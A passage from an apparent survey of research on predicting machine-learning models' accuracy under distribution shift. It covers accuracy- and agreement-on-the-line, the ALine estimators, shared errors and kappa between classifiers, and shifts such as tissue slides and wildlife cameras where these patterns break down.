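A line also doesn't show that models make similar mistakes, because in Miller and colleagues' simplified setting it appears even when their errors are independent. Suppose one classifier uses only the first half of the numbers in each input, another uses only the second half, and both are 90% accurate. Their errors are independent because the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. After a shift with α/γ = 0.7, each is about 82% accurate, their errors are still independent, and they both misclassify the same 3.4%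 of inputs. Two classifiers with nearly identical weights would have the same accuracies before and after the shift, but would both misclassify the same 18% or more of inputs.

Mania and Sra compared how often each pattern of right and wrong answers among three real ImageNet classifiers occurred on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. They covered 274,560 patterns, leaving out those in which all three models were right or all were wrong. No pattern's frequency rose by more than 38% of its original value plus 0.8 percentage points. In Recht and colleagues' test, PNASNet was the best classifier on the original pictures and NASNet the best on the new ones, and each was wrong on 27.8% of the new pictures. Even if their dominance probability was at the 9% maximum on the original pictures, this limit implies that both were wrong on at least 13.8% of the new ones. If their errors had been independent, both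 would have been wrong on 7.7%. Their kappa on the new pictures was therefore at least 0.30, so the shift did not make their errors independent, although it could have made them either more or less alike.

On CIFAR-10 the same method gives no useful limit. Some patterns became up to 2.7 times as common on the remade test set, plus up to 2 percentage points. Typical error rates rose by a similar factor, from 6.5% to 14.8% for one standard network, so the increase in these patterns alone doesn't show whether errors became more or less alike. Yet the accuracies of Miller and colleagues' 1,060 models on that test set fitted a line with an R² of 0.995.

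## Agreement on the line: pairs of neural networks without labels

An accuracy line can predict a model's accuracy after a shift, but finding the line requires labelled examples from the new data. Baek and colleagues plotted pairs of neural networks, with each pair's agreement on ID data on one axis and its agreement on OOD data on the other. The pairs also fell on a line, and it was nearly the same as the accuracy line. They called this pattern *agreement on the line*. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so anyone with a few networks and many unlabelled new inputs can find the agreement line and use it to estimate the accuracy line.

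### Eight shifts and three properties

Baek and colleagues mostly reused the networks that Miller and colleagues had trained, leaving out the older kinds of model. That gave them at least 150 networks for each of seven shifts, and for ImageNetV2 they took 50 published ones. On the probit scale, they found three properties:

- When accuracy follows a line closely (an R² of at least 0.95), so does agreement.
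- When both do, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy follows a line only loosely (an R² of at most 0.75), agreement is similarly loose.

They chose the cut-offs to sort these eight shifts into strong and weak cases. On further shifts, the change was gradual, with the two lines closer together where the fit was better.

| Shift | Slope: accuracy / agreement | Intercept: accuracy / agreement | R²: accuracy / agreement |
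|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (remade test set) | 0.842 / 0.857 | −0.216 / −0.205 | 0.999 / 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another remake) | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 / 0.972 | −0.309 / −0.274 | 0.997 / 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 / 0.870 | −0.228 / −0.239 | 0.995 / 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 / 0.766 | −0.289 / −0.266 | 0.974 / 0.974 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
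| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 |
| Tissue slides | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 |

On satellite images, the slopes are almost identical and the intercepts differ a little. A network with 80% ID accuracy would have 73.8% OOD accuracy by the accuracy line and 75.2% by the agreement line. Among the six good fits, the two lines match worst on CIFAR-10.2. A network with 95% ID accuracy would have 83.6% OOD accuracy there by the accuracy line and 87.6% by the agreement line, which is 4 points too high.

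To check whether such differences were noise, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of ten networks for each shift and compared the two slopes within each group. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line was steeper by 0.03 to 0.12. With only ten networks per group, though, this test could easily miss a modest difference. On ImageNetV2, for example, the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.06.

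The same pattern appeared outside image classification. For 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews, agreement followed a line with an R² of 0.94. Baek and colleagues also repeated Miller and colleagues' added-noise experiment, and agreement, too, followed a line more closely when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures.

The matching lines are surprising because agreement is defined without reference to the right answer. The link is trivial if one of the two networks is perfect, since their agreement then equals the other's accuracy, but pairs of poor networks also fell on the line.

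An earlier result by Jiang and others comes closer to an explanation. Two networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points, agree about as often as they are right, provided that the networks as a group are *calibrated*. For example, when a calibrated group gives an answer 70% probability, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Agreement on the line also covers pairs with different designs, for which agreement often differs from accuracy, and pairs of snapshots of a single network. Baek and colleagues saved one network every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training pictures and another after every pass through ImageNet, and the agreement line for the pairs of snapshots matched the accuracy line well.

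On CIFAR-10 with fog, logistic regression, kernel machines, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks all lay on one accuracy line. When Baek and colleagues measured agreement within each family, it also followed a line in several of them, but only the neural networks' agreement line had the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Random-features models, simplified networks whose first layer stays random, came closest among the others, with a similar slope on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

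### From agreement to an estimate of accuracy

Baek and colleagues turned the match into two ways of estimating OOD accuracy. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each network's ID accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure every pair's agreement on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line, OOD agreement = *a* × ID agreement + *b*.
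4. Put each network's ID probit accuracy through the same line and convert the result back to a percentage.

On CIFAR-10.1, the fitted agreement line has *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the line maps the probit value of 1.645 to 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

ALine-S uses a network's OOD predictions only to fit the line. The second method, ALine-D, also uses how far each particular pair lies from it. Assume that a pair's average accuracy and its agreement both follow the same line, and subtract one equation from the other. The intercept *b* cancels, which leaves

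average OOD accuracy of the pair = OOD agreement + *a* × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement),

with every quantity in probits. So a gap between accuracy and agreement on ID data carries over to OOD data, multiplied by the slope. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ID data and agree on 88% of it, a gap of 0.107 in probits. If the slope is 0.8 and they agree on 75% of the OOD data, their average OOD accuracy should be about 78%.

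Each pair gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the OOD accuracies of the individual networks. Two networks give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three networks, which give three equations with three unknowns. With more than three, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

The table compares the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, with that of two other label-free methods. *Threshold confidence* sets a confidence level so that the share of a network's ID answers below it equals the network's ID error rate, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD answers above that level. *Raw agreement* uses a pair's OOD agreement as the estimate of its average OOD accuracy.

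| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Threshold confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
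| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Tissue slides | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

On the eight shifts where the lines fit well, ALine-D was off by less than 2 points on six, by slightly more than 2 on ImageNetV2 and by almost 4 on CIFAR-10.2. On the other two shifts, where the lines don't fit well, it was off by about 5 points. That was still better than most of the alternatives, although averaging the network's confidence did slightly better on the wildlife cameras, where it was off by 4.46 points.

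Both methods work with few networks. With three networks, the error was below 1.8 points on fog and about 2.5 on ImageNetV2. Snapshots of a single network also worked, with somewhat larger errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

Raw agreement gives poor estimates of accuracy but can still rank networks well. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict OOD performance, the rank correlation between agreement and true accuracy was 0.979 on the cell images and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Calibration had failed on both sets, so ranking doesn't seem to require the calibration that Jiang's explanation assumes.

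Baek and colleagues stress that ALine's users can check whether the agreements follow a line and distrust the estimates if they don't, while the other methods have no such warning. But the check can fail. Suppose a new hospital's scans look just like the old ones, but its doctors count borderline cells as tumours. Two networks would agree exactly as often as before, and the agreements would still fall on a line, but both networks would be less accurate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that if a shift can be of any kind, more unlabelled data describe the new inputs more precisely but can't reveal which labels go with them. An estimate without labels therefore always relies on some assumption about the shift. ALine assumes that the agreement line matches the accuracy line, and the evidence for this is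 that the two have matched on many of the shifts tested so far.

### Why the two lines might match

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) gave the first theoretical account in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They studied random-features models that predict a number instead of a class. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the shift changes its covariance. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The models on a plot differ in width, the number of random features.

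Suppose the models have more random features than training examples and no regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. For two models trained on the same examples with different random features, Lee and colleagues' formula then splits into two factors:

disagreement = (factor that depends on the width) × (factor that depends on the data).

Moving from ID to OOD data changes only the second factor, so the ratio of OOD to ID disagreement is the same at every width, and the points lie on a line through the origin. If the two models are also trained on different examples, the formula gains a term that depends on the data but not on the width, which gives the line an intercept. The prediction error follows a line with the same slope, but its intercept can differ, which is a weaker match than Baek and colleagues found in real networks. With regularisation, the line is only approximate.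 There is no line if the models share their random features or have fewer features than training examples.

Lee and colleagues also ran such models on real images, and the results count against Baek and colleagues' third property. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, on corrupted pictures from a small version of ImageNet and on tissue slides from a new hospital. Prediction error didn't follow a clear line, especially on the last two. Lee and colleagues attributed this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which can't be detected from disagreement. In this experiment, a good agreement line would have wrongly suggested that accuracy followed a line too, though the models were much simpler than the networks Baek and colleagues tested.

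Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, returned to classification, using linear classifiers on the two clouds of points from Miller and colleagues' proof. They first considered shifts that only rescale the clouds. For these shifts, the proof gives an exact accuracy line with slope *m* and no intercept. Agreement also depends on the *similarity score* ρ, which measures how closely two classifiers' weights point in the same direction, after adjusting for the covariance of the data. It equals the correlation between the random parts of their scores. Shifts that only rescale the clouds do not change ρ.

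The formula shows why ρ matters. If two classifiers each have 90% ID accuracy, a shift with *m* = 0.6 lowers both to 78%.

| Similarity score ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement predicted by the accuracy line | Actual OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.3% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 0.9 | 93.8% | 82.2% | 89.4% |

The agreement line matches the accuracy line only for moderately similar pairs, because classifiers with unrelated noise agree too rarely after the shift and near-copies agree too often. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter searched numerically for the range of ρ in which agreement stays within 0.05 probits of the accuracy line, and fitted a formula to that range. For two 90% classifiers, the formula gives a range of about −0.08 to 0.82 for a mild shift (*m* = 0.9), 0.12 to 0.45 for *m* = 0.6, and only 0.10 to 0.15 for a severe shift (*m* = 0.2).

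So why would trained classifiers land in this range? Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter model a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random starting direction. Since random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles, two such classifiers resemble each other only as far as both have learned the right rule. When the clouds are round, this gives

expected ρ = x₁ × x₂ / x*²,

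where x₁ and x₂ are the two classifiers' ID probit accuracies and x* is that of the best possible classifier. If the best classifier is 99.2% accurate, two 90% classifiers have an expected ρ of about 0.28, near the middle of the range for *m* = 0.6. If the best one is only 92% accurate, two 90% classifiers must be much more alike, with an expected ρ of about 0.83, and the match fails. In simulations, classifiers trained in the ordinary way had about the same similarity scores as these mixtures. For the most severe shift, though, even the mixtures left the agreement line.

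The argument also holds only if the data vary in many directions. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, random directions are no longer reliably at right angles to each other, ρ differs a lot from pair to pair, and the agreements scatter.

A lower bound addresses the opposite possibility, that agreement follows a line when accuracy doesn't. If a classifier well below the accuracy line is paired with the best classifier, which is nearly always right, their agreement is nearly the same as the first classifier's accuracy, so the pair should lie off the line too. The proved version bounds only one of the three terms that make up a pair's distance from the line. If the best classifier is 99.2% accurate, the worst is 80% accurate, and *m* is 0.8, then for some pair this term must be at least 93% of the worst classifier's distance from the accuracy line. The other two terms could in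 principle cancel it.

To test the theory, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of CLIP, the picture-and-caption model, and tested them on 19 kinds of distorted CIFAR-10 pictures. On most distortions, the accuracy and agreement lines both fit well. On six, accuracy followed a line more closely than agreement did. With random pixel noise, the R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement, while for fog and motion blur it was 0.99 for both. As the theory predicts, the variation in CLIP's representations of the six problem sets was concentrated in fewer directions. A user of ALine would have seen the weak agreement line and mistrusted accuracy estimates that might have been fine, which is safer than trusting bad ones.

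### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly trained their original networks for tens or hundreds of passes through the training data. Today people more often start from a *foundation model*, a large model already trained on broad data, and briefly adjust it for the task (*fine-tuning*). Several fine-tuned versions of one foundation model may remain so alike that they make the same mistakes on new data and therefore agree too often, like the near-copies in the table above.

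Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this with CLIP and with language models such as GPT-2 and OPT. They made the versions differ in one of three ways: the random starting values of the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer; the order of the training examples; or the random subset of examples used for training.

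Only varying the last layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, so the versions agreed almost as often after the shift as before it, even though their accuracy had dropped. ALine would therefore greatly underestimate the drop. On distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, ALine-D's average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers, 37% with reordered data and 36% with subsets. (An error of 15% on a true accuracy of 60% is 9 points.) When Saxena and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the source of randomness didn't matter.

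The match also appeared across different language models. When Saxena and colleagues combined fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, accuracy and agreement both lay on one line for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier work had found that image foundation models trained on different data lie on different accuracy lines. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models' training texts were more alike, which would also make the models' agreement less surprising.

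The comparison covers only shifts on which agreement had an R² above 0.95, which excludes the tissue slides and wildlife cameras. For questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 4% of the true score, compared with 24% for threshold confidence. ALine-D was less accurate on images. Its error was 13% to 18% on a set that mixes photographs, clip art and product pictures, and 8% on ImageNetV2, where threshold confidence was off by 3%.

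Two of their findings qualify the earlier claims. Linear classifiers on CLIP's representations also showed the match, so it isn't confined to neural networks trained end to end. But agreement did not reliably predict accuracy across different pretrained models used without fine-tuning. That matters more now than in 2024, since people mostly give current language models instructions instead of training them further.

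*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that when label-free methods take signals only from the model under evaluation, those signals become less reliable if a shift biases the model's predictions. It compares the model with a reference that includes a separate foundation model. ALine already compares several models, but this criticism also applies to it if they all come from the same foundation model.

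### Predicting agreement one input at a time

An agreement line describes averages over a whole data set, so it can estimate how often two models will agree on foggy pictures, but not which pictures they will agree on. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, from one model's representation of a picture, whether other models would represent it similarly.

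Ma and colleagues measure how similarly models represent a picture, rather than whether they give the same answer. For each picture, they find the 50 ImageNet training pictures that each model represents as most similar. The score is the average share of these neighbours that one chosen model has in common with each of the others. Two models could have different neighbours and still give the same answer, or have the same neighbours and give different answers. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the score from the chosen model's representation alone.

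On held-out ImageNet pictures, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.71 to 0.75, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues then tested the CLIP-based predictor on shifted pictures without further training.

| Pictures | Correlation of predicted and measured scores |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, three versions | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.51 |
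| Nine other data sets (aircraft, pets, food and others) | 0.41 to 0.66 |
| Pixel noise, three mildest levels | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Pixel noise, fourth level | 0.65 |
| Pixel noise, most severe level | 0.39 |

Mild shifts barely affected the predictions, but severe ones made them much less useful. At a correlation of 0.39, the predictions account for only about 15% of the variation in the measured scores. Correlation also shows only whether the predictor orders the pictures roughly correctly, so a predictor that overestimated the scores of all noisy pictures could still do well. In three examples that Ma and colleagues show with increasing noise, the prediction error grew from 0.013 to 0.037 as the models' neighbours moved apart.

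They also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's representations of the nine other data sets and compared each picture's predicted disagreement with how wrong the classifier was about it. The average rank correlation was 0.21, slightly higher than the 0.18 for measured disagreement. So a classifier is a little more likely to get a picture wrong when the models represent it differently, but the correlation is too weak to identify the errors.

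## Fog on CIFAR-10: what the agreement line implies for shared errors

An engineer can use an agreement line to roughly estimate how accurate two networks will be in fog. Anyone who uses the second network to check the first also needs to know how many foggy pictures both will get wrong. Baek and colleagues published lines for accuracy and agreement but not for shared errors, so the shared error rates and kappas below are calculated from those lines, not measured.

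### The missing quantity

Two models agree on an input if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer. Take two equally accurate models and write *p* for their accuracy, *s* for their shared error rate, and *r* for the fraction of shared errors on which they give the same wrong answer. Each model errs on 1 − p of the inputs. Adding the two error rates counts the shared errors twice, so at least one model errs on 2(1 − p) − s of the inputs, and both are right on the rest, which is 2p − 1 + s. This gives

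agreement = 2p − 1 + s + r·s,

and solving for the shared errors,

s = (agreement + 1 − 2p) / (1 + r).

For two models of equal accuracy, the formula that Geirhos and colleagues use for kappa then becomes

kappa = (s − (1 − p)²) / (p(1 − p)).

If the accuracies differ, their sum replaces 2p in the first two formulas, and kappa needs its general form.

We can't calculate *r* from accuracy and agreement alone. Suppose two networks are each right on 900 of 1,000 clear pictures and agree on 900. If they never give the same wrong answer, they are both right on all 900 pictures where they agree and both wrong on the other 100, and kappa is 1. If they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, they are both right on 850 pictures and both wrong on 50, and kappa is 0.44.

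### Two networks in fog

For fog, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.282 on the probit scale, which the accuracy line maps to 0.841, or 80.0% accuracy under fog. The agreement line maps an ID agreement of 90% to 0.876, or 80.9% agreement under fog.

The table shows what these numbers imply if the models give the same wrong label in half of their shared errors on clear pictures, and that fraction is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in fog.

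| | Clear pictures, r = 0.5 | Fog, r = 0.3 | Fog, r = 0.5 | Fog, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each network | 90% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Agreement | 90% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Shared error rate | 6.7% | 16.1% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3.3% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Shared error rate if independent | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Shared errors as a multiple of that | 6.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
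| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

If *r* stays at 0.5, the networks fail together about twice as often in fog, but kappa hardly changes. If *r* changes, kappa can rise or fall by more than 0.1 at the same accuracy and agreement.

Shared errors rise in fog whatever the value of *r*. These two networks share errors on 5% to 10% of clear pictures, depending on *r*, and on 10.5% to 20% of foggy ones. The lowest possible figure in fog is only just above the highest possible figure on clear pictures, so a small error in either line could make the ranges overlap.

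The ratio of shared errors to the independence figure falls from 6.7 to between 3.1 and 4.0, but this doesn't necessarily mean the networks have become more independent, because the ratio's maximum falls with accuracy. Two networks that err on exactly the same inputs share 10 times as many errors as independent ones if each is 90% accurate, but only 5 times as many if each is 80% accurate. The ratio can therefore fall even when kappa rises, as happens in the column for r = 0.3.

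### How much the answer depends on the starting point

The example starts from networks that agree exactly as often as they are right. The original experiments on this equality, by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), showed that it depended on how the networks differed. They trained copies of one network design on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with a hundred classes, to about 32% accuracy. The copies agreed on 30.5% of the test pictures when they differed in their training pictures, starting values and order of training, but on 40.6% when they differed only in their starting values.

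The theory that agreement equals accuracy assumes calibration. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration got much worse when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CINIC-10, a similar collection with pictures from another source. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that agreement will still equal accuracy after a shift. The two will still be equal if the agreement and accuracy lines coincide and the pair's agreement equalled its accuracy on ID data.

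The results change when a pair's agreement rate is higher or lower than its accuracy. In the next table, both networks have 90% accuracy on clear pictures and 80% in fog, and *r* is 0.5 throughout.

| Agreement, clear → fog | Shared errors, clear → fog | Kappa, clear → fog |
|---|---|---|
| 86% → 75.8% | 4.0% → 10.6% | 0.33 → 0.41 |
| 90% → 80.9% | 6.7% → 14.0% | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| 94% → 86.7% | 9.3% → 17.8% | 0.93 → 0.86 |

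All three pairs lie on the same agreement line. Kappa rises for the least similar pair and falls for the most similar one, while shared errors rise for all three.

The small changes in kappa are also within the method's error. ALine-D's average error for accuracy in fog was 1.45 percentage points. Kappa for the middle pair would be 0.57 if the true accuracy in fog were that much above 80%, and 0.67 if it were that much below. If the agreement line had coincided with the accuracy line, agreement in fog would have been 80.0% instead of 80.9%, and kappa would have been 0.58. A one-point difference in agreement is trivial when estimating accuracy, but it changes kappa considerably.

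Fog is also one of the distortions that the lines fit well. The 80% is an average across five levels of fog, which Baek and colleagues pooled. Models given images from only the thickest fog would presumably make more shared errors than the average suggests, because the mix of easy and hard inputs would be different.

### What *r* might be

If two networks that were both wrong picked at random among the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes, they would match one time in nine, so *r* would be 0.11. Real networks probably match more often, because some classes look alike and a network that misclassifies a cat is likely to label it a dog. Fog might raise *r* by leading both networks to answer "aeroplane" because of the pale grey background, or lower it by blurring the pictures so much that the wrong answers scatter.

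Kim and colleagues measured *r* directly for language models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On another collection, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models had higher values, so *r* might fall when a shift lowers accuracy, which would push kappa up. This is uncertain because the study compared different models on the same questions, and the same two models could behave differently on harder questions.

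The simplest remedy is to label some foggy pictures. With 400 labelled pictures chosen at random, an engineer could measure a shared error rate of 14% to within about 3.4 points, without using *r* or either line. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* argues similarly that checking calibration requires labels, and someone who has labels might as well measure the error directly.

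### Tasks with two classes

The difficulty disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", because *r* is then always 1 and

s = (agreement + 1 − 2p) / 2.

Accuracy and agreement together now determine the shared error rate exactly. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same relation in another form, in which one model's accuracy minus the agreement equals the other model's error rate minus twice the shared error rate. If agreement equals accuracy, the left side is zero, so the shared error rate is half the error rate. When one model errs, the other therefore has a 50% chance of erring too.

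Putting this into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = 1 − 1/(2p).

Two models that are each 90% accurate and agree 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.44. If a shift lowers both accuracy and agreement to 60%, kappa falls to 0.17. When one model fails, the other still fails half the time, but by chance alone it would now fail 40% of the time instead of 10%.

| Accuracy and agreement | Shared error rate | Shared error rate if independent | Kappa |
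|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 10% | 4% | 0.38 |
| 60% | 20% | 16% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Between 90% and 60%, kappa falls by more than half while shared errors quadruple.

Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrate the last row with two models and four inputs. Each model is right on two inputs, they agree on two, and they are both wrong on one. Agreement equals accuracy, which is the pattern ALine relies on, and the models' errors are independent, but neither model is more accurate than a coin toss.

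With more than two classes, the corresponding formula is kappa = 1 − r/((1 + r)p) when agreement equals accuracy. So if the accuracy and agreement lines coincide and r stays fixed, kappa falls as accuracy falls. In the fog example, kappa stayed almost level only because the agreement line is slightly above the accuracy line at that point.

### Which number to watch

When one model checks another, the dangerous cases are those where both give the same wrong answer, because nothing alerts the user. The frequency of these undetected errors is *r* times *s*. In the fog example with *r* at 0.5, it rises from 3.3% of all pictures to 7.0%. If the user accepts every picture on which the networks agree, 3.7% of the accepted answers are wrong on clear pictures and 8.6% in fog. Kappa is a poor guide to how common these errors are and can even move in the opposite direction. Of the three fog columns,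 the one with the lowest kappa (0.52) has the most undetected errors, and the one with the highest (0.76) has the fewest. In the two-class example, a third of the accepted answers are wrong once accuracy falls to 60%.

Kim and colleagues saw the effect of these matching errors when they used one language model to grade the answers of others. The grading model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers on questions it got wrong.

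The rate at which pairs of networks make errors together doesn't determine how often a majority vote fails. If three networks are each wrong on 20% of foggy pictures, and every pair is wrong together on 14%, the right answer could fail to get a majority on anywhere from 14% to 26% of pictures. The rate is lowest if the shared errors all fall on the same pictures, and highest if they are spread out so that two networks are often wrong while the third is right. A vote could therefore do better or worse than a single network, but it would fail more often than the roughly 10% expected from independent errors.

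*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how far these measures can differ for the same models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. The paper attributes this to the models failing together, though the vote also gives weaker models the same weight as the best one. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions.

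That last figure matters most if the danger is that every model fails at once, as it is for a backup system or for a person who can recognise the right answer when any model offers it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its language models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option, but in six of the seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. A measured shared error rate can therefore include some errors that the models didn't make.

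## Tumour slides, camera traps and chest X-rays: shifts where the lines break

Both lines fitted the fog data almost perfectly, but Baek and colleagues found poor fits for tissue slides from a new hospital (R² of 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement) and for new wildlife cameras (0.738 and 0.424). Other studies have since found shifted data on which models with higher ID accuracy even tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

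### Why equally accurate models scatter

Each picture in Camelyon17, the tissue collection, is a small patch of a microscope slide, and the model has to predict whether it contains tumour. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue to make the cells visible and in how they photograph the slides, so the same kind of tumour can look different in pictures from different hospitals. In iWildCam, the wildlife collection, the cameras differ in angle, lighting and background.

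Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on Camelyon17. Those with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The spread remained large after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't make ID accuracy a better predictor of OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

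A likely reason is *underspecification*, in which several different learned rules do equally well on the training data and the ID test. A network could recognise tumours by the shape of the cells, or by a shade of dye that happens to go with tumours in the training hospitals. Either rule might reach 95% accuracy there, and their accuracies would differ only at a hospital with a different dye. Which rule a network learns can depend on something as arbitrary as its random starting values. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks of one design that differed only in the random seed, and found similar ID accuracies but different OOD accuracies.

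Miller and colleagues also suspected that the test set contributed to the scatter. Many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so a large test set may contain few distinct examples. They imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling data sets with altered copies of a small number of pictures. Using few distinct test pictures increased the OOD scatter much more than using few distinct training pictures did. Some of the scatter on tissue slides may therefore come from a lack of variety in the test patches.

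The wildlife-camera models don't all fall on one line, partly because pre-trained networks follow a separate one. Miller and colleagues have an untested guess that ImageNet prepares networks for unfamiliar camera angles because its photographs show things from many viewpoints. Satellite pictures are all taken from above, so such preparation would help less there, and pre-training did leave the satellite line unchanged.

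ALine, Baek and colleagues' method of estimating accuracy from agreement, would mislead users in different ways on the two badly fitting shifts. On tissue slides, the accuracy and agreement lines nearly coincide, giving OOD accuracies of 74.5% and 75.9% for a network with 95% ID accuracy. But real networks with that ID accuracy have OOD accuracies anywhere between 50% and 95%, so neither estimate is much use for an individual network. On the wildlife cameras, the two lines differ. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 71% and the agreement line gives 60%.

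### Better on familiar data, worse on shifted data

In 2022, Florian Wenzel and others published a large comparison of ID and OOD accuracy on many data sets. Sometimes the models lay on a rising line, a vertical line (similar ID accuracy, different OOD accuracy) or a low horizontal line (all models had low OOD accuracy), and sometimes they showed no trend. Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling line, and reported seeing no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues suspected that falling lines existed and that the usual way of choosing models hid them.

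They tested this on Camelyon17, using ten networks that the benchmark's makers had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the training data, with ten new seeds each time, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then repeated this with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalises them for responding to the same features, which gave another 24,000.

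In nearly all ten networks, training the ordinary classifiers for longer made them slightly more accurate on the familiar hospitals and less accurate on the new one. The gain on the familiar hospitals was so small that some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers, which covered a wider range. Their accuracy on the new hospital rose with their accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point, then fell. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that longer training raised both accuracies along a single line.

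To imitate earlier studies, Teney and colleagues then discarded most of their data, keeping only the ordinary classifiers that had trained for ten passes. When they put all ten networks on one plot, the falling lines disappeared and left a vertical line like the one Wenzel's group had reported. Each network's classifiers had formed a falling line at a different height, but a plot with only one training length per network can't show those lines.

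Choosing models by ID accuracy has the same effect. Suppose one training run passes through these three stages:

| Stage | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 94.0% | 85% |
| Middle | 94.5% | 80% |
| Late | 95.0% | 72% |

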